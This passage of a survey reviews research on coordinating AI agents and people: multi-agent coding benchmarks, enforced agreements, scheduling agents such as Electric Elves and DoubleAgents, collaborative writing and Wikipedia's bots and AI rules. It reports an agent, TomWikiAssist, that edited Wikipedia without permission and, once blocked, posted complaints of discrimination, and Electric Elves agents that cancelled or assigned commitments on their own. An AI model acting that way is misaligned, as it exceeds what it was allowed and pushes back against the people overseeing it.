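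In 85 of the pairs, the obvious solutions conflict, but a joint solution exists. For instance, one person wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters and another wants it in descending order, so both agents rewrite the same line. In the other 70 pairs, the two pieces of code have to share an interface. One agent might write a function that returns a plain list, while the other writes code that requires labelled entries.

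The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests on 85 of the pairs. Cost is the amount of text the models processed and produced, weighted roughly by price, relative to a single agent given both requests.

| Arrangement | Conflicting requests: success | Cost | Shared interface: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
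| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| Two at once, aware but unable to communicate | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| Two at once, with free messaging | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| Two at once, with agreed checkpoints | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |
| Two at once, with messaging and each other's requests | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |

When the agents took turns, they recovered most of the loss on conflicting requests at almost no extra cost, because the second agent could see what the first had done. Six combinations of other models and agent software gave similar results. On average, their success on conflicting requests fell from 60% with one agent to 19% with two agents unaware of each other, and returned to 60% when the agents took turns. However, agents working in turn have to wait, and the wait grows with every agent in the queue.

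A single Opus 4.8 agent that could use the tests to correct its work satisfied 98% of the conflicting pairs of requests, while two agents working at once, each with the tests for its own request, satisfied only 38%. Lack of programming skill was therefore not the main problem.

The agents' messages were better than those in CooperBench. In 88% of conversations about conflicting requests, the agents discussed the relevant piece of code, and in 59% they reached a concrete agreement. But they mostly checked for messages at the beginning and end of their work. They left about a third of the messages unread, and read only 21% to 23% before making their first edit.

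When each agent also knew the other's request, the agents assigned an owner to the disputed code in 85% of conversations about conflicting requests. Naming an owner seemed to help, as 61% of runs with an owner succeeded, compared with 29% of runs without one. In 15% of conversations, one agent did both jobs and the other withdrew, which is reasonable for two agents but would leave most of a larger team idle.

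Taking turns is risky too, because the second agent may undo the first agent's work. This happened in 23% of handoffs on conflicting requests. When it did, both requests succeeded in only 26% of runs, compared with 55% when it didn't. Showing agents the history of earlier edits made overwriting more common. The transcripts suggest that agents often mistook someone else's edits for failed attempts at their own task. An agent revising the guideline for the lawyer could similarly "correct" a dose limit that the clinical lead had included on purpose.

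### Agreements that software can enforce

An agent may ignore a message, forget a promise or read a warning too late. Several systems from 2026 therefore leave part of the coordination to ordinary software that controls what the agents can do.

One approach, described in Nikolaev's *Claim Plane* (2026), is to make each agent list in advance the edits it will certainly make and those it may need. The software lets compatible plans proceed and makes conflicting ones wait. A possible edit reserves nothing at first. If the agent later tries to make it, the software checks it against all the agents' current plans and allows or blocks it.

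Nikolaev tested the system on only six tasks from CooperBench, to see whether the mechanism worked. A strict version of the system succeeded on all six, but only by making every pair work in turn. Ordinary turn-taking succeeded on four, and a more flexible version succeeded on three. With so few tasks, chance could explain the differences.

*AECP*, by Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), goes further and removes free-form messages. A lead agent plans the program and assigns its parts to three workers, who communicate only through two kinds of structured record. One stores a useful discovery with the part of the code it concerns, and the software shows it to any worker who opens that part. This addresses the problem of messages arriving long before anyone needs them.

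The other kind of record is a contract that describes an interface. It turns a promise into something the software can check:

1. A worker declares what its part will provide.
2. The software creates placeholders, so that other workers can start writing code that uses the part.
3. When the worker submits the finished part, the software compares it with the contract and rejects it if it finds a mismatch.
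4. If the contract changes, the software stops workers who rely on it from finishing until they have read the new version.

The guideline's drug list could work the same way. If the pharmacist added a drug, the lawyer could not mark the chapter on accidents as finished before reading the new list. The lawyer would still have to judge whether the change mattered. Likewise, the software in *AECP* can check names and formats but not whether the code does the right thing. A similar check could confirm that every dose has a unit but not that the dose is safe.

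Across five models and three sets of programming jobs, *AECP* passed an average of 52.1% of the tests, compared with 47.1% for a single agent and about 41% for a team that messaged freely. A model that can do the whole job well alone has less to gain from a better way of dividing it. With Opus 4.8, one of the strongest models in the trial, *AECP* had little or no advantage over a single agent, scoring 68% against 65% on one set of jobs and 70% against 71% on another.

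*RELIC* lets the agents make their own rules. After running into a problem, an agent can propose a rule, and if the team adopts it, the software applies it from then on. In one run, repeated failures led to a rule that the team had to compare any interface change with the written specification and provide up-to-date test results before anyone could approve it. The software enforced this rule 211 times.

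Du and colleagues also tested how much enforcement adds to the rules themselves. New agents with no inherited rules passed 25.4% of the tests, those given the rules as text passed 34.6%, and those whose software also enforced the rules passed 41.2%. Enforcement probably helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain, since the gain was 6.5 points with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 15.6.

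On 47 CooperBench tasks, Opus 4.6 succeeded 26 times alone, 13 times as ordinary partners, and 28 times as two partners using *RELIC*. *RELIC*'s score of 79.1% on all the valid tasks is harder to interpret, because the rival teams used GPT-5.5 instead of Opus 4.6 and because Du and colleagues were auditing the tasks while they ran their own system on them.

### How large a gain has to be

Some of these gains are only a few points, and the same agents can produce different results from one run to the next. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, measured how much results vary when coordination cannot be the cause. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 customer-service tasks under three arrangements, two of which passed on warnings about earlier failures. On the first attempt there were no earlier failures to report, so all three should have performed about equally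 well.

The two arrangements with warnings nevertheless differed by a statistically significant 18 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the experiment, the difference was 3 points in the other direction. In the cleanest comparison, the two runs together were consistent with a spurious gain of up to 12 points. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then found that seven of ten published gains from methods of coordinating agents were smaller than 12 points.

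One run of 100 tasks is therefore poor evidence for a small improvement. The seven gains could still be real, since they came from other models and tasks, and in a small test on airline bookings the spurious difference was close to zero.

The difference between 28 and 26 successes therefore doesn't show that a *RELIC* team beats a single agent. The rise from 13 to 28 is much more convincing. So is the fall from 62% to 16% for unaware agents in a shared codebase, since every other model in that study also did much worse. The main *RELIC* experiment used three models on ten larger programming jobs and repeated each job three times. Teams completed 19.8% of the groups of related requirements with *RELIC* and 14.1% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 3.0 to 8.6 points, which is reasonable evidence of a modest benefit. However, the teams with *RELIC* also used 70% more tokens,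 the units of text that models process.

### How many agents to use

A job that could be divided among several agents is sometimes better given to one. Xue and colleagues let a lead agent choose the number of workers for each of 104 programming jobs. It chose a single worker for 39 of them, and those jobs took 46% less time than with three workers, with no loss of quality. A single agent was best on small programs, while teams were more useful on large ones.

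A 40-page guideline is a small job by these standards, and one agent can draft all of it. That avoids merging chapters from different writers and makes it easier to keep definitions and units consistent. The people would then divide the decisions instead of the chapters. The pharmacist would be responsible for the drug list and the engineer for the facts about the pumps, and the agent would use their answers wherever they applied.

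The pharmacist and the engineer would still have to discuss dose limits that the pumps can't enforce. If the clinical lead worked alone with the agent, there would be only one possible pairing instead of 28, but somebody would still have to know what the pumps can do.

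## Scheduling, chasing and handing over

Even if one agent drafts all 40 pages of the guideline, it will often have to wait for people. In week seven, the lawyer's comments on chapter three are four days late, the clinical lead is about to go on leave, and the editor is looking for an hour when all four parties can meet. Scheduling meetings, chasing late work and handing work over were among the first coordination tasks developers tried to automate, beginning in the 1980s.

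### Meetings, reminders and handoffs

To arrange the meeting, the editor needs to know more than the four calendars show. The clinical lead may use their empty Thursday afternoon to catch up on patients' records. The sponsor might move another appointment, but only if the editor explains why this meeting matters. If somebody has to join at seven in the morning, the editor will probably avoid asking the most senior person, or whoever accommodated the others last time.

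Chasing the lawyer takes similar judgement. A reminder on the first day looks impatient, and one after two weeks comes too late. Copying in the lawyer's boss would probably get the comments quickly, but it could annoy the lawyer, and the editor may need a favour from them next month.

*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how people make these judgements when they organise university seminars. Guest speakers are doing the organiser a favour, so the organiser can't just send them a link to a booking page. Some organisers follow up after two days of silence, and others wait a week. Some invite famous professors first, while others start with close colleagues. If a student and a professor want to speak on the same date, an organiser may ask the student to move.

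A handoff depends on what the person leaving tells the person taking over. Before going on leave, the clinical lead should tell a colleague which parts of the alarm chapter are finished, who is waiting for the rest, and that the lawyer has already rejected one version of the opening. Many hospitals use a checklist called I-PASS when staff hand over patients at the end of a shift. The outgoing clinician explains how ill the patient is, summarises the case, and lists what remains to be done and what might go wrong. The incoming clinician then repeats the main points back, which gives the positive evidence of understanding that Clark and Brennan describe. A written note allows no such check and often omits the reasons for decisions, as the machine-learning team's slide decks did.

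### Requests and promises

The best-known early attempt to automate chasing was The Coordinator, a messaging program for office work. Flores, Graves and colleagues (1988), in *Computer Systems and the Design of Organizational Interaction*, based it on a theory that people coordinate mainly by making requests and promises. Terry Winograd, a computer scientist who had developed the theory with Fernando Flores, was one of the paper's co-authors. A request went through these steps:

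1. The sender chose "Request" from a menu and wrote the message in ordinary words.
2. The program prompted for three optional dates: when to reply by, when to finish by and when to send an alert.
3. The recipient chose to promise, decline, make a counter-offer or report that the work was already done. They could also commit to giving an answer by a certain day.
4. Once the recipient had promised, "Decline" disappeared from the menu. They could still cancel, with or without making a new promise.
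5. The conversation stayed on the list of open ones until somebody completed the work or closed the matter in another way, for example by withdrawing the request.

With such a program, the editor could list every promise due this week, and the lawyer could list everyone waiting for a reply. Flores and colleagues left the interpretation of messages to the users and had the program track the dates. They point out that "Noon?" can be a clear request between two people who often have lunch together.

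Suchman (1993), in *Do Categories Have Politics?*, objected that the menus were a way of disciplining people. A speaker's intention often takes shape only as others respond, so choosing a label in advance can settle something still open. The labels also created a record that colleagues could later use to hold each other to account. If the lawyer writes "I'll try to look at it this week", neither "Promise" nor "Decline" is accurate, and the lawyer may have been vague on purpose.

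One answer to Suchman is that large organisations need some uniformity, as they do in their accounts, because people who rarely meet can't clear up every vague remark in person. But The Coordinator's designers reported, in a passage Suchman quotes, that the system worked best where users were confident of their position and power. People from four organisations that have never worked together may not have that confidence. Suchman also cites field reports in which people used some parts of the system and ignored others.

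An agent built on a language model can now read the lawyer's email and update the list itself, so people don't have to do the labelling. This makes Suchman's other worry more serious, because the agent might record "I'll try" as a promise without the lawyer knowing. The editor could reduce that risk by having the agent show each party the commitments it has recorded for them.

### Who does the extra work

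Early meeting schedulers searched everyone's electronic calendar for a free hour. This helped the person calling the meeting, but everyone else had to keep a calendar up to date, and many of them had no other use for one. Grudin (1994), in *Groupware and Social Dynamics*, explains that when people didn't update their calendars, the software booked them at times that only seemed free, and the feature went unused. Even one or two people without a current calendar could make it unreliable for the whole group.

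A company can sometimes force people to cooperate. In one of Grudin's examples, a voice-messaging system failed at first because too few people used it, and succeeded after top management removed the receptionists who had been taking messages. The guideline's parties share no management that could do this.

People also have priorities they would rather not make explicit. One scheduling system that considered the importance of meetings failed because participants didn't want to admit publicly that some of their meetings mattered little. In another company, any employee who reported a "priority problem" to a work-management system received automatic requests to send progress reports to the chief executive. Employees stopped reporting problems. When the system flagged their silence to an administrator, they wrote a program that periodically opened their files and changed the dates. The company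 eventually removed the system.

An agent can reduce some of this extra work by emailing people who don't keep a calendar and picking the dates out of their replies. But it can also give those people more work. When reminders take the editor no effort, the lawyer may receive five instead of one, and has to read each one and decide whether to answer.

### The Electric Elves

In June 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California began using software agents to manage its meetings. Nine people usually had a personal agent each. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes how an agent tracked its user's location through calendars, computer activity and satellite positioning. If the user seemed likely to miss a meeting, the agent sent a message asking whether to cancel it, delay it or go ahead without them.

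The condition for asking, given in the discussion of scope as *p* × *R* > *c*, assumes that somebody will answer. The early Elves sometimes waited indefinitely for users who were out of reach, so the builders added a time limit. When it expired, an agent acted on rules it had learned from its user's past choices. One agent had learned a wrong rule from a few examples, and when its user didn't reply in time, it volunteered him for a presentation. In other reports on the system, the builders described an agent that cancelled a meeting with the division's director, and another that postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. The second agent followed its rule correctly, but the rule didn't include the nuisance to everybody else.

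The builders then changed how the agents decided when to act alone. They used a Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing a series of actions when the results are uncertain. Each agent weighed the harm of keeping colleagues waiting against the likelihood and harm of a wrong decision, and it could reconsider as time passed. Under one of the resulting policies, the agent asked the user what to do five minutes before the meeting, waited when the meeting was due to start, and postponed it by 15 minutes if the user was still missing five minutes after the start time. A short postponement is sensible when the agent is unsure, because it does little harm if the user arrives a moment later.

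The agents monitored 1,128 meetings and rescheduled 230 of them, while people rescheduled another 55. These figures don't show how many of the 230 changes the users would have made themselves, but Chalupsky and colleagues report that group members rarely had to email each other about being late any more.

The agents also held auctions to choose who would present at research meetings. In six of the eight auctions reported, the agents chose the presenter without human help. People intervened in the other two because of unusual circumstances, such as a visiting speaker. One of the six presenters the agents chose had been listed as willing but not capable.

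The users belonged to the builders' own research group and were presumably more patient with the system than most office workers would be. They let it post their locations on a web page so that colleagues could find them. In *Electric Elves*, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) looked back on the project and drew lessons about privacy, social norms and how much an agent should decide alone.

### Fixed workflows and changeable ones

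Workflow software manages handoffs by passing each job through a set sequence of steps. In the 1990s, John Bowers, Graham Button and Wes Sharrock studied a British printing firm that had installed such a system. The print workers had kept work moving by looking ahead, starting some jobs early and helping out at each other's machines. The software required them to take jobs in order and record each step, which interrupted their work. They worked around it, for instance by entering some records afterwards.

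Similar software later managed teams of strangers. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues assembled teams of paid experts from online labour markets. They divided each project into linked tasks so that software could manage the handoffs, such as passing a designer's sketches to a programmer when they were ready. Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine then studied six crowd teams, totalling 22 workers, that followed such workflows to build web projects. The workflows gave the workers a useful common plan but often kept them from changing it when the work didn't go as expected.

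All of these systems relied on a simplified picture of the work, such as a list of promises, a calendar or a sequence of jobs. People had to interpret that picture and correct it when it didn't match the work. For example, a secretary can prevent a bad booking if they know the manager is unavailable during an hour the calendar shows as free. If the software makes such corrections difficult, people stop using it or enter false information, as the employees who changed the dates on their files did.

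Some of the same researchers then built flash organisations, which made repairs easier. The software again represented a crowd of hired experts as a formal structure, with roles, teams and a chain of command. But members could propose changes to the tasks or the structure during the work, and the software applied a change once somebody with authority accepted it. These groups completed projects in product design, software development and game production. Formal plans can therefore support open-ended work if people can change them as they go. People still had to notice that the plan was wrong and agree on a better one.

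Developers face a similar choice when they link several calls to a language model. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) reviewed 107 papers to see which crowd techniques could be reused in these chains, such as collecting several independent answers to get more varied ideas. A chain whose steps are all fixed in advance is likely to struggle with surprises, as the crowd teams did. An agent that picks its next step after reading the latest reply can adapt more easily, but somebody has to make sure it adapts as its user would want.

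### Learning an organiser's habits

DoubleAgents, the system Long and colleagues built for seminar organisers, tries to do this by turning the user's corrections into rules. The user enters the speakers and dates, uploads some old emails as examples of style and starts with a list of preset policies in plain English. One policy is to give up on anyone who hasn't answered after three emails. The system then works in a cycle:

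1. The coordination agent summarises who has been invited, who has replied and which dates are open.
2. It selects the policies that apply and proposes a plan, such as reminding a professor who has been silent for two working days.
3. The user approves or changes the plan, and then does the same with the individual actions and the draft emails.
4. If a reply raises something that the policies don't cover, the agent stops and asks. When a speaker wants to talk by video, for example, the user might answer "Zoom is allowed."
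5. The system saves the answer as a new policy and uses the user's edits to improve later drafts.

A dashboard shows the assignments, calendar and message history, so the user can check a proposal without searching an inbox. Users can also rehearse with simulated speakers, which reply in a minute or two instead of a week.

Long and colleagues tested two parts of the system separately. On 30 scenarios, the system scored 0.70 out of 1 for choosing the right policies, on a measure that penalises both wrong choices and omissions. It scored 0.27 or less when it worked from the raw details of speakers and dates instead of a summary. It correctly judged whether to stop and ask for 93 of 100 test replies. In the other seven, it would have interrupted needlessly or missed a surprise. The system used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, and newer models may do better.

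Ten people then used DoubleAgents for about an hour on each of two consecutive days to arrange a simulated seminar with four speakers. Their average comfort with letting it draft emails rose from about 5.7 to nearly 6.8 out of 7. They were less comfortable letting it send emails without approval, though that score also rose, from about 3 to 4.3. They reported relying on the system more and finding the work easier on the second day, but the drop in effort fell just short of statistical significance.

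Participants remained reluctant to let the agent send clarification emails by itself, such as one asking a speaker what "possibly in October" means. To write one, the agent has to notice what is unclear, decide whether it matters and find a question that won't annoy the speaker. One participant explained that the plan and the policies usually don't cover these messages. Participants also valued that the agent stopped when it was unsure. One skimmed a reply and thought everything was settled, until the agent flagged an unresolved problem.

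The participants were aged 21 to 30, and all used generative AI every day. Their ratings show that they grew more comfortable, which is weaker evidence than fewer mistakes or hours saved would be. The study did not compare DoubleAgents with ordinary email. The researchers also wrote the simulated speakers' personalities, so the rehearsals may have been easier than real correspondence.

Two doctoral students then used the system for real events.

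| | Autumn seminar | Workshop panel | Spring seminar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | First | Second | First |
| Speakers invited | 10 | 6 | 11 |
| Days in use | 7 | 4 | 12 |

Both organisers rehearsed for at least two hours, using personalities based on the real candidates. The first said the system saved a lot of time, but found that "real life is super complex" and had to rehearse again. They adjusted the agent's tone, formality and how often it followed up, and wanted every speaker to feel special. The second trusted the system partly because its policies were visible and editable, and liked that they could check progress without going through an inbox.

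Both organisers kept the final say over every action, so the deployments don't show what would happen if the agent sent emails unsupervised. For six speakers, two hours of rehearsal might take longer than writing the emails by hand. The time is easier to justify for someone who organises a seminar every term and can reuse the policies.

The guideline's editor could use such a system to chase the lawyer. The system would track the deadline, draft the reminder in the editor's style and stop if the lawyer replied with a question about fees. The editor would still have to decide whether to phone the lawyer's boss. A group would also find it harder than one person to settle on a policy such as "remind people after two working days". Each DoubleAgents organiser only had to teach the system their own habits, but the sponsor and the clinical lead may disagree about how hard to press a lawyer they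 both need.

### Finding out who knows what

Chasing the lawyer is relatively simple because everybody knows the lawyer has the missing comments. Often, though, nobody is sure who has the information. If the editor asks which hospitals have reported pump failures at night, the clinical lead, a pharmacist and someone in maintenance may each know part of the answer.

*LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (Jhamtani, Andreas and Van Durme, 2025) introduces PeopleJoin, a benchmark that tests whether agents can do this work. In its main part, an agent receives a question from one member of an invented organisation of 2 to 20 people played by a language model. Each person holds a different document. The agent can search short, sometimes inaccurate descriptions of what people know, message people and combine their replies into an answer. Some information is split between two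 people, some questions have no answer, and some people can only refer the agent to a colleague.

GPT-4 Turbo performed best of the three models tested. The table compares its results on 500 questions with those of two cruder strategies and an ideal agent.

| Strategy | Score out of 100 | Messages per question |
|---|---|---|
| Choose whom to ask | 54.8 | 9.0 |
| Send everyone the original question once | 34.6 | 11.4 |
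| Ask nobody else | 19.2 | 4.1 |
| Ideal agent | 100 | 7.0 |

Sending everyone the same question produced more messages and worse answers, because a person who holds only part of the information may not be able to answer the whole question. The agent that chose whom to ask reached an average of 89% of the people it needed, but only 61% of those it contacted were needed. It usually recognised when a question had no answer, scoring 87.5 on those questions, but it scored 50.0 when information was split between people and 38.0 when it had to follow a referral.

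Jhamtani and colleagues read 40 of the imperfect runs. In 30% of them, the agent missed somebody relevant and gave a wrong answer. In another 20%, it missed somebody but said its information was incomplete. In 25%, it worded a question so badly or so narrowly that a colleague who could have helped thought they had nothing relevant. An agent working on the guideline might ask the pharmacist for a "table of maximum infusion rates" and be told there isn't one, because the pharmacist calls the same document a dosing chart. A human colleague would probably have explained what they needed the table for.

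Agents made other mistakes in the second part of the benchmark, where they collected news articles and wrote summaries. In 38% of the 40 runs examined, the agent failed to ask a follow-up question when one person had several useful documents. In another 38%, a passing comment led it to end the conversation early or drop the original goal.

To check the simulation, the researchers had a real person play one of the colleagues in each of 100 question-answering tasks. The agent scored 50, compared with 44 when every colleague was simulated, and exchanged slightly more messages because the humans asked more questions back. So the simulated colleagues seem realistic enough for this purpose. But GPT-4 Turbo was already an old model when the benchmark appeared, and current agents would probably score much higher.

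The benchmark's main simplification is that it ignores how quickly or reliably colleagues reply and how busy they are. Better models would not correct this. In the guideline project, the pharmacist may be on a ward all day and answer only half of the question on Friday, so an agent gathering information there also has to chase people. In Muses-Bench, which tests agents that serve several people, even the best model failed to arrange about one meeting in five. Jhamtani and colleagues also warn that too many requests from AI agents could overwhelm their recipients. If all four parties send their own agents to the pharmacist, somebody will have to combine the questions or limit their number.

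A clinical lead who wrote the guideline alone would still need facts from the pharmacist and the maintenance department. They would also have to manage handoffs, because an agent that starts a new session has only what the last session left in its files. If nobody wrote down why the clinical lead rejected a sentence on Monday, the agent may put it back on Tuesday.

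## Writing a shared document together

By week eight, the agent has drafted every chapter of the guideline and all four parties have the same file open. The clinical lead is correcting doses in chapter two while the lawyer rewrites its opening, and the editor wants them both to stop for an hour so that the cross-references stay correct. Word processors have long let several people type in one document at once and reliably combined their edits, but the people still have to work out who may change what.

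### What co-writers do besides writing

In the early 1990s, Ilona Posner and Ronald Baecker interviewed people about documents they had written with others, and grouped the arrangements by who wrote and who controlled the file. One person may write for the whole group or record what a meeting agrees. Several people may each write a part, or compose sentences together. Control of the file varies separately. One person can keep the master copy, the group can pass it round, each writer can hold their own part, or everybody can have access to everything. The guideline's parties might all have access until week nine, when the editor takes over the master copy for the final checks.

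Judith Olson and colleagues returned to the subject in 2017, studying the editing histories of student teams that used Google Docs. The students wrote sometimes at the same time and sometimes separately, and moved freely between writing and editing. They also kept material in the document that wouldn't appear in the final version, such as links, the teacher's instructions and notes to each other. An agent told to tidy the guideline could easily delete a line like "ask pharmacy before changing this", which the writers still need even though readers don't.

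Writers often comment on a passage when they could change it themselves. *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek, 2026) cites earlier research in which edits carried social meaning and co-writers could take them as criticism. That research recommends presenting revisions as possibilities, especially to people one doesn't know well. If the lawyer deletes "never" from the clinical lead's sentence about a dose limit, the clinical lead finds the sentence weakened and has to guess why. A comment asking whether there are exceptions takes longer to deal with, but the clinical lead can answer it and keep control of the wording.

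Ida Larsen-Ledet and Henrik Korsgaard describe such behaviour as territorial. Writers become attached to particular passages, partly because they know those passages best, and co-writers respect the attachment for the sake of the relationship. This keeps people who don't understand the clinical lead's dose table from changing it, but it can also leave a bad paragraph uncorrected if three people notice the problem and each thinks somebody else should fix it.

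At the end, somebody has to make the text sound as if one person wrote it. An agent can do most of this in minutes, but some differences in wording are deliberate. In a document that sets rules for hospitals, for example, a lawyer may have had a reason to write "should" in one place and "must" in another, and an agent that used the same word in both would change what hospitals have to do.

### Wording that several groups can share

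In 1989, Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the term "boundary object" for something that different groups can use together without agreeing on what it means. Each group can adapt it to its own purposes, but it stays stable enough for all of them to recognise it as the same thing. They studied a natural history museum in Berkeley, California, whose scientists relied on amateur collectors and trappers for specimens in the early twentieth century. A trapper might want money for an animal that the museum's director wanted as evidence about evolution. They could still cooperate because the museum had standard methods for recording where and when each animal was caught.

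A nurse could use the guideline's dose table to set a pump, a purchasing manager could use it to check which pumps can reach the listed rates, and a lawyer could read it as a record of what hospitals ought to have known. They don't need to agree on what the table is for.

Vague wording can also help the parties agree on a document, though less securely. Suppose the guideline says that only "trained staff" may change a pump's settings. The clinical lead takes this to mean anyone who has done the hospital's one-hour course, while the lawyer takes it to mean anyone who has done the manufacturer's two-day course. If the editor asks the agent to define every term, the agent has to choose one of these meanings, and the parties then have the dispute in week nine that the vague phrase had let them avoid.

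Sometimes they should have that dispute. Ward managers will use the rule to decide who can work at night, so two readings of "trained staff" could leave a ward without anyone qualified. The same problem arose with "safe practice". If "trained staff" appears only in the foreword, where the charity thanks them, defining it would gain nothing. An agent can list the vague terms and the ways each party might read them. Someone who remembers the negotiations should then decide which ones to define, because the text doesn't show whether people left a phrase vague on purpose or through carelessness.

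### How Wikipedia's editors coordinate

Volunteers write Wikipedia without a manager or a deadline, and its software keeps a public record of almost every change and discussion. This lets researchers count coordination work that would leave no trace in most projects. Aniket Kittur and colleagues reported in 2007 that the share of edits made to articles had fallen from about 90% in 2001 to about 70% in 2006. The other edits were to pages for discussion, rules, maintenance and the editors themselves. Not all of those edits are coordination, but the trend suggests that a group spends a larger share of its effort on organising itself as it grows.

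Most busy Wikipedia articles have a talk page, where editors discuss changes. *How Did They Build the Free Encyclopedia?* (Ren, Zhang and Kraut, 2023), a literature review of 217 articles about Wikipedia's editors, reports that requests and suggestions about editing make up between 59% and 72% of talk page comments. Most people who edit an article never join these discussions. In one study, more than five times as many people had edited an article as had posted on its talk page.

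Editors also turn the outcomes of old disputes into policies, so that the next person can cite a rule instead of repeating the argument. One policy forbids an editor from reverting, or undoing, other people's changes to a page more than three times in 24 hours, and it cut reverts by half. Vague policies work less well. Ren and colleagues describe "power plays" in which groups of editors try to gain control of an article by imposing their own reading of a policy everyone can support, such as the one requiring a neutral point of view. The rules became so complicated that editors now have one that lets them ignore any rule that prevents them from improving the encyclopedia.

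### When more editors improve an article

Kittur and Robert Kraut asked in 2008 whether articles get better when more people edit them. They compared two ways of coordinating. Explicit coordination meant discussion, which they measured by the number of edits to the talk page. Implicit coordination meant that a few people did most of the work and so set a direction for the others. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. If *n* editors make *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ edits and the average is *m*, then

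*G* = (the sum of |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| over all *i* and *j*) / (2*n*²*m*).

The coefficient is 0 when everyone makes the same number of edits and approaches 1 when one person in a large group makes nearly all of them. For four editors who make 70, 10, 10 and 10 edits, it is 360/800, or 0.45.

Discussing an article and having a few editors do most of the work were both associated with greater improvements in its quality, especially early in its life. As the number of editors rose, discussion became less useful, but concentrating the work continued to help. Additional editors improved an article only if the group coordinated suitably, and otherwise they made it worse.

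These are correlations, and articles that attract one devoted writer may improve for that reason alone. Ren and colleagues report that a later study of 50 science and technology articles found no direct effect of concentration on quality. They suspect that the choice of articles explains the difference, since Kittur and Kraut had used 147,360 articles of every quality. Kittur and Kraut later studied many wikis besides Wikipedia. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Beyond Wikipedia*, both discussion and concentrated work seemed to manage conflict more effectively as a wiki grew.

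The 2008 study supports a guideline of having one person shape the draft early and letting the others react to it. A draft from one agent wouldn't necessarily bring the same benefit. The agent might make 95% of the edits, which would give a very high Gini coefficient, while following contradictory instructions from four people. The articles probably benefited from having a writer with a consistent idea of the whole, which an agent's share of the edits doesn't measure.

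### What bots took over, and what happened when one stopped

Wikipedia's editors have handed work to bots, programs that run without supervision, since its early years. In 2002, a bot created about 30,000 articles on American cities from census data. Researchers counted 1,601 registered bots as of February 2019. Bots made 4% to 5% of all edits in 2006, and their share later reached about 16%. The most common kind repairs links, files and formatting. Others tag articles that need attention, update lists, archive old discussions or deliver messages.

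A volunteer who wants to run a bot must first tell a group of experienced editors what it will do and roughly how many pages it will affect. If they approve, the bot runs for a short, closely watched trial before its full release. Such a bot makes a narrow set of changes that people have already agreed to.

The best-known bots fight vandalism. ClueBot NG has checked every edit to the English Wikipedia since 2010, and reverts those it classifies as vandalism, usually within seconds. Its operators have to choose how many false alarms to allow. With a limit of one per 1,000 legitimate edits, the bot catches about 40% of vandalism, according to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*. An older setting allowed 2.5 per 1,000 and caught about 55%. Additional filters keep the actual number of false alarms below these limits. The stricter setting prevents up to 150 wrongful reverts per 100,000 legitimate edits,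 but leaves human editors more vandalism to find.

In the first half of 2011, ClueBot NG broke down four times, for periods of days to weeks. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) used these breakdowns as natural experiments and found that bad edits stayed up almost twice as long before somebody reverted them. Editors and other programs reverted a smaller share of edits while the bot was down, but they eventually caught the ones they had missed. Wikipedia could manage without the bot because other people and tools were already doing the same job. The guideline's parties may not manage as well if they rely on one agent to notice when two chapters use different definitions, because nobody else will be checking if it stops.

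Bots also affect people's willingness to contribute. Ren and colleagues cite evidence that a revert by a bot is more likely to drive away promising newcomers than a revert by a person. Another bot, which removes links that break the rules, didn't have this effect. Its messages were longer and friendlier, gave the specific reason for the removal, and explained how the bot worked. If the messages made the difference, an agent that has to undo the lawyer's change should at least explain why.

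Two bots can also undo each other's work. Over ten years, bots on the English Wikipedia reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, compared with three times for human editors. But bots make far more edits than people, and reverts of one bot by another were at most 1% of all bot edits. Only about 1.5% of those reverts involved two bots that had undone each other more than twice on the same article. Usually, their developers had unknowingly given them opposing tasks. When the developers found out, they settled the conflict on a talk page.

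### Wikipedia's rules on AI-written text

Editors treat language models far more strictly than bots. In 2025, the English Wikipedia adopted rule G15, which lets administrators quickly delete pages with clear signs of unreviewed machine writing. In March 2026, it banned using language models to write or rewrite articles, though editors may still use them to correct their own prose and to help with translation (InternetUA, *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті*, 2026). The Ukrainian edition adopted similar rules in May, under which editors who use a model to translate must know both languages and check the result carefully (InternetUA, *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ*, 2026).

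The English Wikipedia also blocked an AI agent called TomWikiAssist for editing without permission. Unlike older bots, which stop when blocked, the agent then began publishing posts complaining of discrimination against AI.

Accuracy is one reason for the strictness. In *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (Kitson, 2026), Jimmy Wales calls the invention of facts by AI "very, very bad", despite improvements in newer models. He would not let AI edit directly, but thinks agents could alert editors to obscure news they would otherwise miss. The accuracy objection might weaken as models improve. But *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes the ban as a way to protect a "purely human-written corpus", and that reason would still apply if models were more accurate.

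Enforcing the ban has created new coordination work. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, explains how volunteers on the English Wikipedia handle a passage they suspect is AI-written. They look for telltale phrases, check whether the cited sources support the text, and review the contributor's other recent additions. Their guide advises them to talk to the contributor first, and they can take difficult cases to a public noticeboard. A high score from an AI detector isn't enough for quick deletion, because detectors make mistakes and people sometimes write like AI.

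So one person can add a page of generated text in a minute and leave several strangers with an afternoon of work. The guideline's parties are in a better position, because they have all agreed that an agent will write the drafts and can decide beforehand who will check them. They would have a similar problem if the sponsor had a chatbot rewrite chapter four and pasted in the result without telling the others.

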